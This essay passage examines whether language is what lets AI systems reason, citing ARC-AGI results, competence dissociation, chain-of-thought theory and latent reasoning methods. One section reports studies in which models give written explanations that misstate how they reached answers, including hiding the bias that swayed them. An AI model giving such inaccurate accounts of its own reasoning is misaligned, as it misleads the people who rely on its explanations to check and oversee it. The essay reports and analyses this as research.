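A similar pattern appears in puzzles where the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer only on such puzzles. It solved 44% of the older set, ARC-AGI-1, and 7% of the harder ARC-AGI-2. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports 87% on ARC-AGI-2 from a system built on a language model. The two systems may have been tested on different puzzles, and they also differ in scale. Vakde's training run cost 67 cents, while Frieder's model has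 176 billion weights.

Rothschild's claim that only AI systems trained on language reason broadly has held up well for the systems that exist in 2026. It's harder to say how much of the language-trained systems' advantage comes from language and how much from the scale and variety of their training.

### Is compression the reason?

Rothschild's explanation begins with file sizes. Thirty seconds of a low-quality video call takes up about 2.5 megabytes, and the whole of *War and Peace* takes up about 3. A 15-second video of someone stealing your bicycle would take about 12 million bits. The sentence "your bicycle has been stolen" has 28 characters, which take 224 bits at eight bits each (Rothschild gives 192). The video also shows the thief's coat and the colour of the lock, but if you only need to know that your bicycle has been stolen, the sentence is over 50,000 times more compact.

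File size is only a rough guide to how hard something is to predict, however. An ARC-AGI-3 grid has 64 × 64 cells and 16 colours. If every grid were equally likely, the surprisal of the next one would be

$$64 \times 64 \times \log_2 16 = 16{,}384 \text{ bits}$$

while choosing among 50,000 equally likely words takes only about 16 bits. But if a player knows that pressing a key moves one block one square to the left, the whole next grid is almost certain and its surprisal is close to zero. Rothschild acknowledges in a footnote that probabilities matter more than the number of possibilities. What a learner needs is a description in which the regularities are easy to find.

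Language provides such a description ready-made. An experiment in *DiG-bench* (2026) supports this part of the argument. The researchers rebuilt five of the ARC-AGI-3 games with short strings of text instead of grids. In these versions, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro needed an average of 29 steps per level, and people needed 47. The new versions couldn't reproduce all of the spatial logic, so they may have been easier in other ways too.

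V-JEPA shows that a network can also develop a compact description for itself. Garrido and colleagues compared it with a model that predicted pixels, which did little better than an untrained network on the same tests. That supports Rothschild's view that abstraction helps, but it weakens the step from abstraction to language. (They also tested multimodal language models, which did no better than the pixel model, but those were models of 2024.)

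Text also contains a great deal of explicit reasoning, including proofs, repair manuals, court judgments and arguments about football. A video of a street shows causes and effects but rarely includes anyone's explanation of them. A model trained on text might reason well because it learned from reasoning that millions of people wrote down, whether or not language is an especially good medium for thought.

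Rothschild concedes a version of this problem. A language model learns a language together with a vast store of information recorded in it, so we can't tell from its success which of the two mattered. He adds that the same is true of children. One could separate their effects by training a model on grammatical text about an invented world, with few explanations in it, and testing whether it learned to reason about new situations faster than a model trained on equally informative pictures.

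### Good grammar and poor reasoning

Some existing results already pull language and reasoning apart. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, distinguish two kinds of ability:

- Formal competence is knowledge of a language's words and grammar, including oddities such as "a beautiful five days".
- Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which also takes reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people.

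"Dissociating language and thought in large language models" distinguishes knowing the rules and patterns of a language from using it in the world, which also requires abilities such as reasoning. The paper bases this distinction on evidence that largely separate brain systems handle the two. It warns against inferring good thinking from good language, and against concluding that a system is a bad model of language because it can't do arithmetic.

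GPT-2 had much of the first kind of competence and little of the second. Mahowald and colleagues quote its continuation of "The meaning of life is", which is grammatical but senseless and ends with "people are just machines". The BabyLM models provide more systematic evidence. The best of them matched far larger models at picking the grammatical sentence from a pair, but hardly beat guessing on everyday knowledge. *Left-Right Asymmetry in Predicting Brain Activity From LLMs’ Representations* reports that one model began to write well-formed prose after between 5 and 13 billion tokens of training, with no matching jump in its scores in mathematics and general knowledge.

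This counts against any claim that grammar alone makes a system think. Rothschild instead suggests that the benefit comes from exposure to a large amount of information in linguistic form.

The weaknesses that Mahowald and colleagues reported are now partly out of date:

| Reported weakness | Their example | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | GPT-3 failed at adding three-digit numbers | Overtaken |
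| Reasoning in several steps | Models failed when a problem broke familiar patterns | Overtaken in mathematics |
| Tracking a situation | "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown." | Much improved, judging by the games |
| Stating falsehoods | Models invented facts and cited the wrong sources | Still a problem |
| Understanding beliefs | Small changes to a false-belief story caused errors | Results in mathematics don't bear on it |

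The clearest evidence about reasoning is OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture applies to any network of points joined by lines in which no single line is the only connection between two parts. It says that one can always choose closed loops so that every line lies on exactly two of them. For the edges of a cube, the outlines of the six faces work, because each edge borders two faces. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the conjecture for all such networks since the 1970s, so the model can't have copied the proof from its training text.

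Mahowald and colleagues got very little wrong here, because they never said that functional competence was out of reach. They thought that predicting words might not be enough to produce it, and expected progress to come from further training and from connecting models to other software, both of which current systems use. Mahowald and colleagues also accepted that text contains so much information about the world that a model could, in principle, learn most of functional competence from it. Rothschild agrees with them on that point, but they disagree about whether to call the result a product of language or a set of other abilities learned through language.

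### Why it helps to write out the steps

The intermediate steps that reasoning models write are perhaps the most direct evidence that words can serve as a medium for thought in a machine. A program that repeatedly changes a number by a complicated rule can illustrate why writing these steps helps. If there is no shortcut, nobody can find the result of round 1,000 without first finding the result of round 999.

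A transformer processes each token through a fixed number of layers, one after another. If it has 100 layers and each round takes at least one, it can't get beyond round 100 when it has to answer at once. If it writes down the result of each round, it can read that result back and start again from the first layer. Each pass then has to manage only one round, and the total amount of computation grows with the length of the text. (The figures are invented.)

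In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved more generally that an idealised transformer can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. The transformer has to write out steps, and their number may also grow that fast.

The intermediate tokens don't have to be English in this explanation. In 2024 Jacob Pfau, Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained transformers to write rows of dots in place of reasoning steps. The networks solved some problems that they couldn't solve without the dots, because each dot gave them another place to compute in parallel. But a dot doesn't pass a result on to later steps, so dots wouldn't help with round 1,000.

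Pictures can also store intermediate results. *Memento* (2026) explains that a video model normally forms all its frames together, so it never settles an intermediate result before working on the frames that depend on it. The paper proposes writing the current state of the problem into a frame and starting the next stretch of video from there. The model can then work through a longer problem one step at a time, as a language model does by writing more. The important part seems to be recording a result and reading it back, and words, numerals and program code are all convenient ways to do that. ARC Prize notes that Astra developed its own shorthand for the state of each game.

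### Reasoning without words

Some researchers have tried to remove the words altogether. In a method called Coconut, which Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, the network feeds its internal vector straight back in as the next input instead of choosing a word at each step. On logic puzzles that required searching through many connections, a version of GPT-2 trained this way got 97% right, compared with 77.5% when it wrote out its steps. On school mathematics problems, it got 34% right, compared with 43% with written steps. The network learned this wordless reasoning from written steps, which the researchers gradually replaced with vectors during training.

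Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, tested a simpler method that requires no new training. Suppose that a model gives "add" a probability of 0.6 and "multiply" a probability of 0.4. Normally it picks one of them. In "soft thinking", it receives a weighted mixture of the two as its next input, which might let it pursue both ideas at once. These are the average scores of three models on eight tests of mathematics, science and programming:

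| Model | Ordinary written steps | Mixtures of words |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.5 | 72.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.4 | 80.1 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 83.0 | 79.2 |

The models did worse with mixtures because they almost always continued as if they had received only the more likely word. When Wu and colleagues added some randomness to the mixtures, the models scored higher than they did with ordinary written steps. The models had learned from single words, so their trouble with plain mixtures is weak evidence about what a network could do if it had never used words.

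In *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts*, Borazjanizadeh and McClelland (2025) built a model that stores each sentence it has read as a single vector. An ordinary GPT-2 design needed 33–42% more weights to predict text equally well. This makes it plausible that a code more abstract than words helps in remembering what a text said, but they didn't test whether the model reasons better.

### Steps that don't match the computation

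Even when a model writes in words, the words may not describe what it is doing. Anthropic's researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the answer while another computed that the last digit was 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the 1, the method taught in school.

Miles Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models' written reasoning can also leave out what influenced their answers. They gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, including when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

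Video models provide a parallel. They start with noise and clean up the whole clip in many small steps, and they work out events over those steps rather than frame by frame. People had assumed that the reasoning happens frame by frame because later frames seem to follow from earlier ones. In *Demystifying Video Reasoning*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when noise disrupts the process. Noise in all frames at a single cleaning step reduced the model's score from 0.685 to below 0.3, while noise in one frame throughout the process did much less damage. Early in the process, a maze might contain several faint paths at once, most of which then disappeared.

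If a problem is too long for a language model to solve in one pass, the model has to carry some information forward in the steps it writes. These steps can therefore be necessary for the answer and still be a poor account of how the model reached it. That is why a model's fluent reasoning in English is weak evidence that it thinks in English.

### From models to people

Rothschild treats the models as a "possibility proof" that a system can learn to reason about many subjects from text, without starting from an innate language of thought. Fodor had dismissed this possibility, so the result counts against him. He could reply that a trained model has its own inner code, since some of its features for meaning are the same in English, French and Chinese. That is a fair description of the models, but it doesn't show that the code must be innate, as he claimed.

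The proof doesn't show that people acquire their reasoning this way. Language models are trained on thousands of times more words than a child hears, and most of them start with only text. Children begin with eyes, hands, and brains that evolved to deal with objects and other animals. Infants, jays and people with severe aphasia can all reason to some extent without language, so biological minds evidently have other ways to acquire reasoning.

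Rothschild therefore draws the modest conclusion that language makes some inferences easier for people. He accepts that this is compatible with Fedorenko and colleagues' claim that no tested form of thought requires language. He also thinks that language may have developed partly to help people think. Pinker had argued that people don't need to compress thoughts within their own heads, because the brain's internal connections can carry huge amounts of information. Rothschild answers that compression helps with inference as well as communication. He is probably right that it can help with inference, but that doesn't show that language developed partly for this purpose.

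The models support Chomsky less than they support Rothschild. Chomsky holds that the system that builds sentences also builds thoughts, but GPT-2 and the BabyLM models learned a good deal of grammar without learning to reason well. This also shows only what is possible, so it has the same limits as evidence about people.

An experiment on people could test Rothschild's explanation more directly. If language helps people reason by leaving out irrelevant detail, then doing a verbal task at the same time should hurt their reasoning about a scene most when the scene is full of detail that a short description would omit. As in the study of English speakers' memory for exact numbers, the researchers would need to compare the verbal task with an equally difficult non-verbal one.
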